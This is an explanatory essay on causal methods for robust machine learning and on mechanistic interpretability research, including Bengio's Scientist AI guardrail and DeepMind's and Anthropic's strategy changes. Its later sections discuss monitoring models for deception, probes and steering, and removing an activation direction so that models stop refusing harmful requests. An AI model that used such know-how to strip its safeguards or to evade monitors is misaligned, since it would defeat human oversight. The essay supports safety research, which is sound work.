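Pearl's equations need named variables, but a photograph consists of pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted the robustness of a causal model without having to write one down. Their example is a classifier trained on pictures that show most cows on green pasture and most camels in deserts, which fails to recognise a cow on a beach. Suppose the training pictures come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on grass in one and 90% in the other. The link between grass and cows varies between the countries, while the link between a cow's shape and the label does not. Developers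 usually shuffle the pictures together, which erases this difference.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the groups of data, or environments, apart. It looks for a representation Φ, a set of numbers computed from the picture, such that a single classifier w on top of it is the best possible one in every environment:

minimise Σ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), where w is the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment e

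Here Rₑ is the expected loss in environment e. This is too hard to solve directly, so the practical version treats Φ as the network's whole output, multiplies it by a number w that stays fixed at 1, and adds a penalty:

Σ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

Multiplying the scores by w is the same as dividing them by a temperature of 1/w, so the penalty is zero if temperature scaling, done separately in each environment, would leave the network's confidence unchanged. A classifier that relies on grass fails this condition because grass is better evidence for a cow in one country than in the other, so the same confidence is too low in the first and too high in the second.

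The researchers tried the method on images of handwritten digits, with one label for the digits 0 to 4 and another for 5 to 9. They switched a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. Then they coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

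| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training produced a network that relied mainly on colour. IRM was about 17 percentage points less accurate on familiar data but about 50 points more accurate on the reversed data, although nobody had specified that colour was the problem. However, the researchers had built the data so that only colour varied, and a complete reversal is an extreme shift.

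### Results beyond the coloured digits

A year later, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when the method can succeed. They assume that every input mixes stable properties with d unstable ones, whose link to the label varies between environments. If the mixing is linear, IRM needs more than d training environments. With d or fewer, some predictor that uses unstable properties meets IRM's condition in every training environment and has a lower loss than the correct one, so even a perfect search would pick the wrong predictor. The coloured digits have two training environments and only one unstable property, but real photographs can have many unstable properties, such as the background, the light and the camera.

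The non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that ignores the unstable properties close to the training data and uses them everywhere else. IRM's penalty can detect this only on training inputs that fall outside those neighbourhoods, and their share is at most

exp(−d × (r − 1)² / 8), for r between 1 and 2

where a larger r means larger neighbourhoods. With d = 100 and r = 2, this is about four inputs in a million. In an environment sufficiently unlike the training ones, the predictor behaves almost exactly as if IRM had never been used. The result does not show that training would actually find such a predictor. It does show that a penalty near zero is poor evidence of a stable rule, for the same reason that a low training loss is poor evidence about regions without data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found failures of the practical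 version even on variants of the coloured digits, most clearly when colour was the stable property and shape the unstable one.

Earlier in 2020, two of IRM's four inventors had run a much broader comparison, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020). They trained 45,900 networks, using nine methods on seven collections of images, and each time held back one environment, such as all the sketches, for the test. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0%, and the best of the nine methods 67.2%.

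On the coloured digits, the result depended on how the researchers chose settings such as λ. When they picked the settings that worked best on held-back data from the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%, averaged over three environments, each used in turn as the test environment. When they picked settings by performance in the test environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM's advantage therefore required information about the shift that a developer would not have before using the model.

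These collections may be an unfair test of IRM, because people labelled most of the pictures by looking at them. The rule that leads from a picture to a label is then much the same everywhere, and ordinary training can learn it. Arjovsky and colleagues had expected ordinary training to do well in such cases, and IRM to matter more when the label comes from somewhere else, as when a network reads X-rays labelled with biopsy results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest images from different hospitals and driving in different cities as better tests.

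Causal methods should be better suited to tables of named variables, since nobody has to find the variables first. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models that used every available variable with models restricted to the variables that influence the outcome, on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. On every task, the models that used all the variables were more accurate, both in the original setting and in the new one. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy between settings.

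*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the supposed causes did not have a stable relationship with the outcome, so the theory's assumptions failed, not the theory itself. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help developers much, because they would have to select causes in the same way and could not know in advance which relationships would hold.

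In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) give the most useful account of when causal knowledge helps. They give two reasons why ordinary training often does better. Developers usually cannot tell from the training data which variables are stable, and the stable ones may predict poorly. They then suppose that the developer also has a few labelled cases from the new setting. In their example, a model that predicts skin cancer from two causes and two symptoms is applied to a population with a different skin tone. One symptom is known to depend on skin tone, and the other might. The developer therefore trains one model on the causes alone and another on the causes plus the uncertain symptom, and uses the new cases to choose between them.

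For linear models, they prove that the number of new cases needed to choose between the candidates grows in proportion to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in their expected loss. Large shifts make Δ large. After the river gauge sticks at 100, one look at the river shows which prediction to use, whereas a slight drift in the gauge could take hundreds of measurements to detect. So causal knowledge is most useful for large shifts and may be no use for small ones, which fits the weak results on ordinary benchmarks.

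### Variables, assumptions and experiments

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) points out that most research on causality takes the variables as given. In causal representation learning, a network has to discover them, for example by finding the objects in a scene from its pixels. The researchers also suppose that a change of environment usually alters only a few mechanisms. If so, a self-driving car that moved from San Francisco to a Boston winter could relearn how its tyres grip without relearning how pedestrians behave.

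Unlabelled pictures alone cannot determine the variables. Suppose that each picture depends on an object's position a and the brightness of a lamp b, which vary independently and follow the same bell curve around zero. Now define

a′ = (a + b) / √2 and b′ = (a − b) / √2

Like a and b, a′ and b′ are independent and follow the same bell curve. Any program that draws pictures from a and b can be rewritten to draw the same pictures, equally often, from a′ and b′. A network that learned a′ and b′ would therefore fit the data perfectly, although nobody could change either one by itself. An experiment can distinguish the two pairs. When somebody dims the lamp without moving the object, b changes alone, but a′ and b′ both change. Without experiments, distinguishing them requires added assumptions, such as a particular shape for the distributions.

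Causal modelling requires work from people that ordinary training does not. They have to choose the variables, or supply data varied enough for a network to find them. They also have to state which variables do not affect which others, since every arrow missing from a causal diagram is an assumption. Where the assumptions are in doubt, they have to run experiments, some of which would be unethical. For example, a hospital that believes intensive care saves lives would not randomly assign severely ill patients to an ordinary ward. A team of doctors can do most of this work for a dozen entries in a patient's record, but nobody has a list of the variables that matter when driving through a busy junction.

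Causal equations allow results to carry over to new places. If only 20% of patients at a second hospital are severely ill, the equations predict a death rate of 10% with intensive care and 20% without it. A trial at the first hospital would have measured death rates of 17.5% and 27.5%. A trial can measure an effect without a causal model, as Alex John London and others who rely on trials rightly say, but its figures apply to the patients who took part. Applying them elsewhere requires another trial or assumptions about what has changed.

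### A theorem with two readings

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, in one sense, networks cannot do without causes, despite the disappointing record of causal methods. The theorem concerns agents, meaning systems that make a decision to achieve some goal. The agent receives information about which interventions have been made on its environment, but cannot retrain before deciding. If it makes the best decision under every mixture of simple interventions, then, for almost all environments, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities for everything that affects its success.

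The proof works by finding the probabilities at which the agent's guess switches. Suppose an agent must guess whether a patient will recover. An experimenter announces that the patient will receive a drug with probability q and will otherwise be prevented from recovering. If the drug leads to recovery with probability p, the best guess is "recovers" whenever q × p is above one half. An agent that switches at q = 0.625 therefore behaves as if p were 0.5 / 0.625 = 80%. The experimenter then repeats the test, withholding the drug instead of giving it. If the agent now switches at q = 0.833, it behaves as if the chance of recovery without the drug were 60%. The difference, 20 percentage points, is the agent's estimate of the drug's effect, which the experimenter has learned without looking inside the agent.

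A second version of the theorem covers imperfect agents. If the agent may fall up to 2 percentage points short of the best possible accuracy, it could switch anywhere between q = 0.6125 and q = 0.6375, which puts p between 78% and 82%. For small shortfalls, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to the shortfall. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions.

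Supporters of causal modelling can cite this in their favour. A system without a good causal model must fail under some intervention, however accurate it is on ordinary tests. A system can learn such a model only if its training data contain enough information to determine the causes, and observational data usually do not.

Richens and Everitt's theorem holds regardless of an agent's design or training, which is a reason not to build causality in. If training on sufficiently varied conditions produces a robust agent, that agent has learned a causal model without anyone writing equations for it. Richens and Everitt suggest that this could help explain how general abilities arise from narrow training goals.

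I think the second reading is right about design but offers little reassurance about safety. The theorem does not show that any existing network is robust enough for it to apply, and its robustness condition is very strong because it covers interventions on every relevant variable. Developers who could confirm that a system meets this condition would already know it is safe under those interventions. Richens and Everitt propose extracting a readable causal model from a capable agent, which would reduce opacity, but somebody would still have to name the variables and pose very many hypothetical cases.

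The original theorem also leaves out tasks in which the agent's decision changes its environment, such as driving. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites later work that extends the theorem to them.

### Causal reasoning in language models

Language models are the obvious test of whether ordinary training can produce causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt note that large models had the best scores on causal reasoning benchmarks, but that researchers disputed whether the models were really reasoning about causes. In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that methods based on OpenAI's GPT models could tell which of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, causes the other in up to 97% of pairs. Matej Zečević and colleagues replied that such models may be "causal parrots", which repeat causal facts that people have written down. The same year, Zhijing Jin and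 colleagues gave 17 language models abstract problems that stated which variables were correlated and asked which causal claims followed. The models did little better than guessing. Models in 2026 are much better at formal reasoning, so the low scores from 2023 should not be taken as a limit.

Pearl's barrier may not apply to language models as he intended. He argued that observations alone cannot answer questions about interventions, but text is full of reports of interventions, from clinical trials to repair manuals, so a model trained on it has second-hand data about them. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found in 2023 that networks trained only to imitate someone else's experiments could run useful experiments on causal structures that were new to them. An AI agent that can run code or operate equipment can also gather experimental data directly.

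But a model cannot settle a new case from what it has read. No textbook records whether a particular hospital noted severity before or after treatment, and the table of deaths is the same either way. A model that reasons well about causes should request this information. If it answers confidently without it, its general medical knowledge has not protected patients. Correct answers alone also cannot show whether it worked from a causal model or from memory, which is one reason some researchers intervene on a network's activations.

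### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who also worked on causal representation learning, has proposed a system that combines causal hypotheses with Bayesian uncertainty. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, calls it Scientist AI. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another answers questions by averaging over those theories. The system is meant to have no goals of its own. People could use it for scientific research, to help build more capable AI safely, or as a guardrail that estimates whether an action proposed by another AI would cause harm:

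P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | do(action), theory) × P(theory | data), summed over theories

If the estimate is above some limit, the guardrail blocks the action.

Suppose an AI agent proposes to close the intensive care unit in the invented hospital. If severity came before treatment, the death rate will rise from 22.5% to 27.5%. If treatment caused the severity, the rate will fall to 20%. The records fit both theories equally well, so if the guardrail starts by giving each a probability of one half, records from a million patients will not change those probabilities. The average forecast is 23.75%, a small increase, but a guardrail that also considers the worst plausible theory would detect a possible increase of 5 percentage points. It could also identify an experiment that would distinguish the two theories. An ordinary network trained on the same records gives no sign that a second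 theory exists.

The proposal includes measures to keep the system from acquiring goals. Its training objective does not depend on what happens in the world after it answers, and its developers may restrict it to counterfactual questions. A forecast that a bank will fail can come true because it makes customers withdraw their money. When the system is asked what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, causing withdrawals cannot make its answer correct.

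One objection is that the guardrail's estimate, like other Bayesian estimates, depends on which theories it includes and their prior probabilities. Another is that a large network has to approximate the sum over those theories. That network may be as opaque as any other, and its probabilities may be least reliable for unfamiliar actions, where a guardrail is most needed. A system without goals can also become part of one that has them if someone repeatedly asks it which action would most probably achieve some aim and carries out the answer.

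Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In July 2026, LawZero released a mathematical framework and a formal safety case, announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes the intended product as an AI that watches, judges and blocks the models a company already runs. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero, according to Fortin's *ALL IN 2026* (2026). A formal safety case derives its conclusion from assumptions, so LawZero's will protect users only if the trained network approximates the Bayesian calculation well enough, including on actions unlike any in its data.

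## The view that networks can be reverse-engineered

A safety case like LawZero's depends on what a large network has learned, which people can't fully determine from its outputs or training objective. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by working out the trained network's computations from its weights and activations. If they succeeded, they would answer Varshney and Alemzadeh's objection to post hoc explanations, because people would be reading the network's actual decision rule.

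### The case for looking inside

The best-known safety argument for this research is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He argues that many risks of AI follow from opacity. Developers who cannot see why a model acts as it does cannot predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out, and they can find ways around its safeguards only by trial and error. Questioning a model they suspect of deception is of limited use, since its answers may also be deceptive.

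Amodei wants a "brain scan" that would very probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or to seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027. Amodei expected that within 5 to 10 years a scan would work even on very advanced AI, but he feared this might be too late, because AI as capable as a "country of geniuses" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

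This is a convincing argument for the value of such a scan, but it sets a high standard. A scan that finds a plan to deceive is useful even if it misses much else, but a clean scan is reassuring only if it would have found a plan if one existed. Researchers therefore also need to know how much of the network they don't understand.

Early work on image networks was encouraging. Amodei describes a neuron that detected cars partly by responding when other neurons detected wheels below the car. Someone who knows that rule can guess that the neuron might miss a car lying on its roof. When Anthropic's researchers turned to language models, they found some neurons that were just as clear, but most responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts.

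### More features than units

Superposition has been the leading explanation for why a single unit often responds to several unrelated features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction, which is a particular combination of activations, instead of its own unit.

For example, suppose a network has two units, whose activations can be negative, and must record whether a picture contains something red, round or striped. It gives the three features directions 120 degrees apart, with red at (1, 0), round at (−0.5, 0.87) and striped at (−0.5, −0.87). If several features are present, the activations are the sum of their directions. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the products, and replaces a negative sum with zero.

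| In the picture | Activations | Reading for red | Reading for round | Reading for striped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Round | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red and round | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two units can store three features perfectly as long as only one is present at a time. With two present, the reading for each falls by half, and with all three present, every reading falls to zero, as if the picture contained none of them. If each feature appears independently in 1% of pictures, these errors affect only about one in 100 of the pictures that contain any feature. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic found that small networks learn such arrangements on their own. When features were rare enough, a network with two hidden units stored five of them, arranged in a pentagon.

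The first unit in the table responds to all three features, so nobody could tell what it represents by looking at it alone. A layer with thousands of units has room for far more directions that barely interfere with one another. According to *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), resolving superposition was the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team by May 2023.

### Sparse autoencoders and what they lose

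A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It takes a layer's activations x, computes a strength fᵢ for each entry in a long list of candidate features, and rebuilds the activations by adding up the entries' directions dᵢ:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here eᵢ · x is a weighted sum of the activations. Training adjusts eᵢ, cᵢ, dᵢ and b, keeping each dᵢ at length 1, to minimise

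|x − x̂|² + λ × Σ fᵢ

The squared distance is the reconstruction error, and the other term penalises using many entries to explain an activation. Nobody specifies the features beforehand. After training, people or another language model name an entry based on the texts that activate it most strongly.

Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". Amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would make 30 million at most about 3% of the total.

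The penalty also distorts the features the autoencoder finds. Suppose a picture contains only "red", so that x = (1, 0), and λ is 0.2. The autoencoder minimises (1 − f)² + 0.2f, which gives f = 0.9, so the reconstruction is 10% too weak. A feature with a true strength below 0.1 disappears. The penalty also favours combined features. If the list has room for an entry that means "red and round", using it for a red, round picture gives a penalty of 0.19, compared with 0.36 for using "red" and "round" together. The autoencoder may therefore list a combination as a separate feature even though the network builds it from two. Later versions avoid the weakening by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the strongest entries, but they still have to reconstruct each activation from few entries, and they still leave an error.

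That error can degrade a model's performance. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4 and replaced the original activations with its reconstructions. The model then performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computation. The list of features left out whatever accounted for the difference, so someone who read only the list would not know what was missing.

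### Experiments on activations

Finding a feature does not show what the network uses it for, so researchers test its use with activation patching, an intervention in Pearl's sense. They run the network on two prompts, copy some activations from one run into the other, and observe how the output changes.

One prompt might ask for the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and the other for the city of the Colosseum. Let D be the network's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". If the experimenter copies activations from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run, the effect is

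effect = (D after copying − D for Colosseum) / (D for Eiffel Tower − D for Colosseum)

With invented numbers:

| Activations copied | Paris minus Rome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.0 | 0% |
| Middle layer, at the word "city" | −3.6 | 5% |
| Middle layer, at the landmark's name | +3.0 | 87.5% |
| All | +4.0 | 100% |

The experimenter would conclude that the middle layer, at the position of the landmark's name, holds most of the information about location. Unlike the evidence from a saliency map, the evidence for this conclusion comes from changing the computation and observing the result.

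Experiments that remove part of a network can understate what that part does, because later parts may compensate for the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair. Suppose one part adds 3 points to the score for "Paris". When an experimenter removes it, a later part that had been nearly idle adds 2 points, so the score falls by only 1. That 1-point drop correctly measures the effect of the removal but understates the 3 points the part adds in normal operation.

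### Tracing one answer

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025, combine features and interventions to trace how a model reaches a particular answer. In one example, Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A model could reach "Austin" in two steps, by first working out that the state is Texas, or it could have memorised that Dallas and Austin go together.

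The researchers first train a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reproduces what a layer computes, instead of only its activations. They substitute its features for the model's own processing blocks. For the prompt in question, they then add back whatever error remains and hold fixed the attention pattern, which determines how much each word draws on earlier ones. Under these conditions, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

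contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The graph has the features as its points and these contributions as its arrows. For a feature that makes the model say "Austin", they might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| "Say a capital" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Dallas, directly | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
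| Unexplained error | | | 0.4 |

Further back in the graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and the word "capital" activates "say a capital". The real graph also contained a direct arrow from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both the two-step route and a shortcut. To test the graph, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the two-step route, because a model that had only memorised the pair would have kept answering "Austin".

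Anthropic estimates that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. Each graph covers a single prompt and, because the method holds attention fixed, does not show why the model attended to some words and not others. For a smaller test model, the substitute network without the added errors chose the same next word as the original only about half the time.

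### Probes and the Jacobian lens

A probe is much simpler. Developers collect texts with and without some property, such as harmful intent, record the network's activations a on each, and fit a small classifier:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a + b)))

Running a probe takes one weighted sum per check, so a company can run it on every conversation. But a probe detects only whether information is present. A network that reads loan forms might encode an applicant's caste because surnames reveal it, and a probe could detect the caste even if the network's decision didn't depend on it.

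An experimenter can test the direction w by changing the activations along it. When researchers removed a single direction from several language models' activations, the models stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding a direction to the activations to change a model's behaviour is called steering.

Probes find only properties that somebody has thought to label. The Jacobian lens, an Anthropic method from 2026, needs no labels and translates a layer's activations into words. A Jacobian is a table of gradients that shows how much each number later in the network changes when each activation h at the layer changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over a large number of positions in texts and applies the average to the activations:

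reading = J̄ × h, where J̄ is the average Jacobian for that layer

The words the lens ranks highest indicate what the layer represents. On the Dallas question, a lens that worked well would show "Texas" at a middle layer.

An average gradient can have the wrong sign for most contexts. If the gradient is 2 in three contexts and −20 in a fourth, noisy one, the average is −3.5. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each, and learns how to weight them, which in practice mostly means discarding the noisy clusters. In their tests, this version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, but they present the work as preliminary. Even a perfect average would be one linear map per layer, so it may miss anything a layer represents differently in different contexts.

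### What would make an explanation correct

Each method produces an explanation of the network, and an explanation can sound right but be false, as the research on saliency maps showed. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed since 2021, provides a standard for judging explanations. In this framework, an explanation is a small algorithm and a statement of where the network stores each of the algorithm's variables. The explanation is correct if changing a variable in the network has the same effect on the output as changing it in the algorithm.

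Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and the proposed explanation is that a certain layer stores s = a + b and later layers add c. A tester runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then copies the activations that supposedly store s from the second run into the first. If the explanation is correct, the network should now output (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. The explanation's score is the share of such tests in which the network gives the predicted answer.

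This test is demanding if the explanation has to name particular units. It is much easier to pass if the variable can be any combination of activations, which superposition seems to require. Suppose the layer only copies a, b and c. A tester can still describe its contents with the numbers s = a + b, b and c. Setting s to 9 while leaving b at 2 and c at 3 forces a to be 7, so the network outputs 7 + 2 + 3 = 12, as predicted. The rival explanation that the layer stores t = b + c also gets a perfect score, even though the layer computes neither sum. For example, setting t to 5 + 6 = 11 while leaving a at 1 also gives 12.

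Two papers from 2025 show that the problem is general. Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. They found many circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, many readings of the same circuit, and several algorithms that passed the tests of causal abstraction. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm can match any network if the translation between them may be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, they perfectly matched an algorithm to a language model that had random weights and could not do the task.

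Causal abstraction is still useful for rejecting explanations, since many proposals fail it. To accept one, researchers also need to limit how complex the translation may be, and they need a theory of how networks store information to set that limit. In the example above, even a simple linear translation was too permissive. Rival explanations matter most for safety when they agree on every tested input but disagree on an untested one.

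### Google DeepMind's change of course

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. To find out whether the method was useful, the team tested it on a practical task, detecting harmful requests. The results, which Lewis Smith and colleagues published in March 2025, led the team to cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

The researchers had expected a probe that used only a few of an autoencoder's features to do better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of request, because a feature with a clear meaning should apply widely. Instead, the ordinary probe did better and was almost perfect even on requests unlike its training examples. A probe limited to one feature could not fit the training examples, and one with about 20 features fitted them well but did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar requests. An ordinary probe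 trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions was also worse, so the reconstructions had lost information needed for the task.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. Its reasons included superposition, self-repair and the growing complexity of agents that take many steps and use tools. The reconstruction error of autoencoders showed no sign of disappearing. It was not just noise, because larger autoencoders kept finding concepts that smaller ones had left in the error. The team also regretted measuring progress by this error, because nobody knew how low it had to be for an autoencoder to be useful.

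They now choose tasks where success would be evidence of progress towards safe AI, and start with the simplest method that might work. For example, when Anthropic wanted to stop a model from recognising that it was being tested, no method, including sparse autoencoders, worked better than steering the model along a direction computed from a single pair of prompts.

The negative results concern cases where researchers already know what to look for. Autoencoders have done better at finding things nobody expected. Researchers studying false answers came across features that were active when a model could recall facts about a person or thing, and others that were active when it could not. Changing these features made the model invent facts or say "I don't know" to easy questions. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) at Anthropic still called autoencoders a "valuable tool" in *Circuits Updates*.

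### Whether networks are too complex to reduce

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had already argued in May 2025, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, that the original goal was a mistake. They compare networks to other complex systems, such as brains and the weather, whose behaviour scientists cannot usefully derive from their smallest parts. A large model's weights fill terabytes, and there may be no accurate account of them short enough for a person to grasp. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting with patterns spread across many units, as psychologists study minds without tracing every neuron.

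Critics also point to the poor record of attempts to reverse-engineer networks. In 2023, for instance, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how a model with 70 billion parameters picked the right letter in multiple-choice questions. Their explanation only partly held when they replaced the letters A to D with random ones.

As Amodei notes, researchers can collect data from an artificial network much more easily than from a brain. They can record every activation, repeat a run exactly and change one number at a time. A network's size is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because no single person has to hold the whole explanation in mind. Nobody knows an entire tax code either, but a specialist can look up the relevant part. AI agents could write and check millions of descriptions, though people would then have to trust the agents.

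A different reply is that the research has been more useful than critics admit. Chris Potts of Stanford lists examples in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. The discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated sequences, led to better designs for another type of network, and a related discovery improved image models. These benefits are real, but they are improvements in performance and do not show that anyone can rule out a dangerous rule in a large model.

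Hendrycks and Hiscott give practical advice similar to Google DeepMind's, and the patterns they want to study resemble the directions that probes and steering use. The DeepMind team's overall impression is that networks contain some clear structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. If that is right, networks are too complex to understand completely, but they can be understood in part.

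### The claim that neurons were legible all along

Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, had concluded by September 2025 that the most ambitious version of the research was "probably dead", in the words of his interviewer, Robert Wiblin. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread the original evidence for superposition, which he had helped to find. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls his essay a working hypothesis.

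The best-known puzzling neuron, in a 2014 image network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The theory of superposition explained this as two unrelated things sharing a neuron because they rarely interfere. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. He also re-examined the circuit that first suggested superposition, in which a car feature appeared to spread across several dog neurons. The theory required a later neuron to read that combination back out, but he found none that did.

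InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons, which Cammarata blames on faults in the network's design. When he retrained the network with ordinary improvements but the same size and data, he could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer. In smaller versions, neurons stood for broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, and did not combine unrelated things.

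For language models, he proposes "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron's meaning grows in branches during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A person who saw only the end result would think the neuron detected unrelated things. If neurons combined meanings arbitrarily, researchers would have to untangle a network before studying it, but a neuron whose meanings are connected by its training history can be understood as it is.

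In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable. He concedes that the new figures depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it.

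A follow-up paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the model's neuron activations raised its loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which is strong evidence that the descriptions capture something real.

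Even if the judge is right 95% of the time, most of the passages it picks out could be false alarms. If a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is 95% accurate on both active and inactive passages, it would pick out about 51 passages in every 1,000, and 50 of them would be false alarms. The removal experiment measures an average loss, which may hide a large effect on a few inputs.

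Understanding individual neurons is also only a step towards understanding what they compute together. If people understood 97% of neurons, and a behaviour depended on 20 chosen at random, there would be a 54% chance that they understood all 20. Cammarata says that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

Other researchers had mixed reactions to the essay. Potts called it little more than a hunch, and Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Earlier in 2026, his group had published a set of networks as a challenge because nobody had fully explained some of them, even though each had fewer than 1,500 parameters.

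### What ambitious and pragmatic researchers still dispute

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a change at Anthropic much like DeepMind's. The team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring activations for misbehaviour that a model does not reveal in its written reasoning, and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues some basic research.

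The change is consistent with Amodei's goal for 2027, which was to detect most problems rather than to understand everything. Lindsey's reasons differ from those of DeepMind's researchers, who were disappointed with the progress of ambitious work. Lindsey stresses that the need for practical tools has become urgent.

Leo Gao disagrees that the field should move this way. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* he argues that researchers have made plenty of progress towards simpler and more rigorously faithful circuits, including in weight-sparse networks. He thinks understanding a mechanism can make it much easier to work out what is going wrong in a model. However, his own sparse networks still need far too much compute for frontier models, so he is relying on methods that do not yet exist.

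The disagreement is partly about how to measure progress. Google DeepMind would judge ambitious work, like all other work, by its results on practical tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this standard selects for whatever beats simpler methods, even if it adds no understanding. One reader of DeepMind's post asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories before having them. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. They still want most researchers to set a time limit and test their ideas on a task, because they have found it easy to fool themselves without such a test.

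The two camps also disagree about how much an incomplete explanation is worth. A probe can catch a kind of deception that developers have examples of, even if nobody understands the rest of the network. But DeepMind's researchers warn that a lie detector that recognises only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could pass a benchmark and miss strategic deception. They are willing to leave the long tail of messy rules unexplained, or to look for ways to limit its effects. A dangerous rule that applies to one input in a million could easily be part of that tail, and neither camp has a method for showing that no such rule exists.

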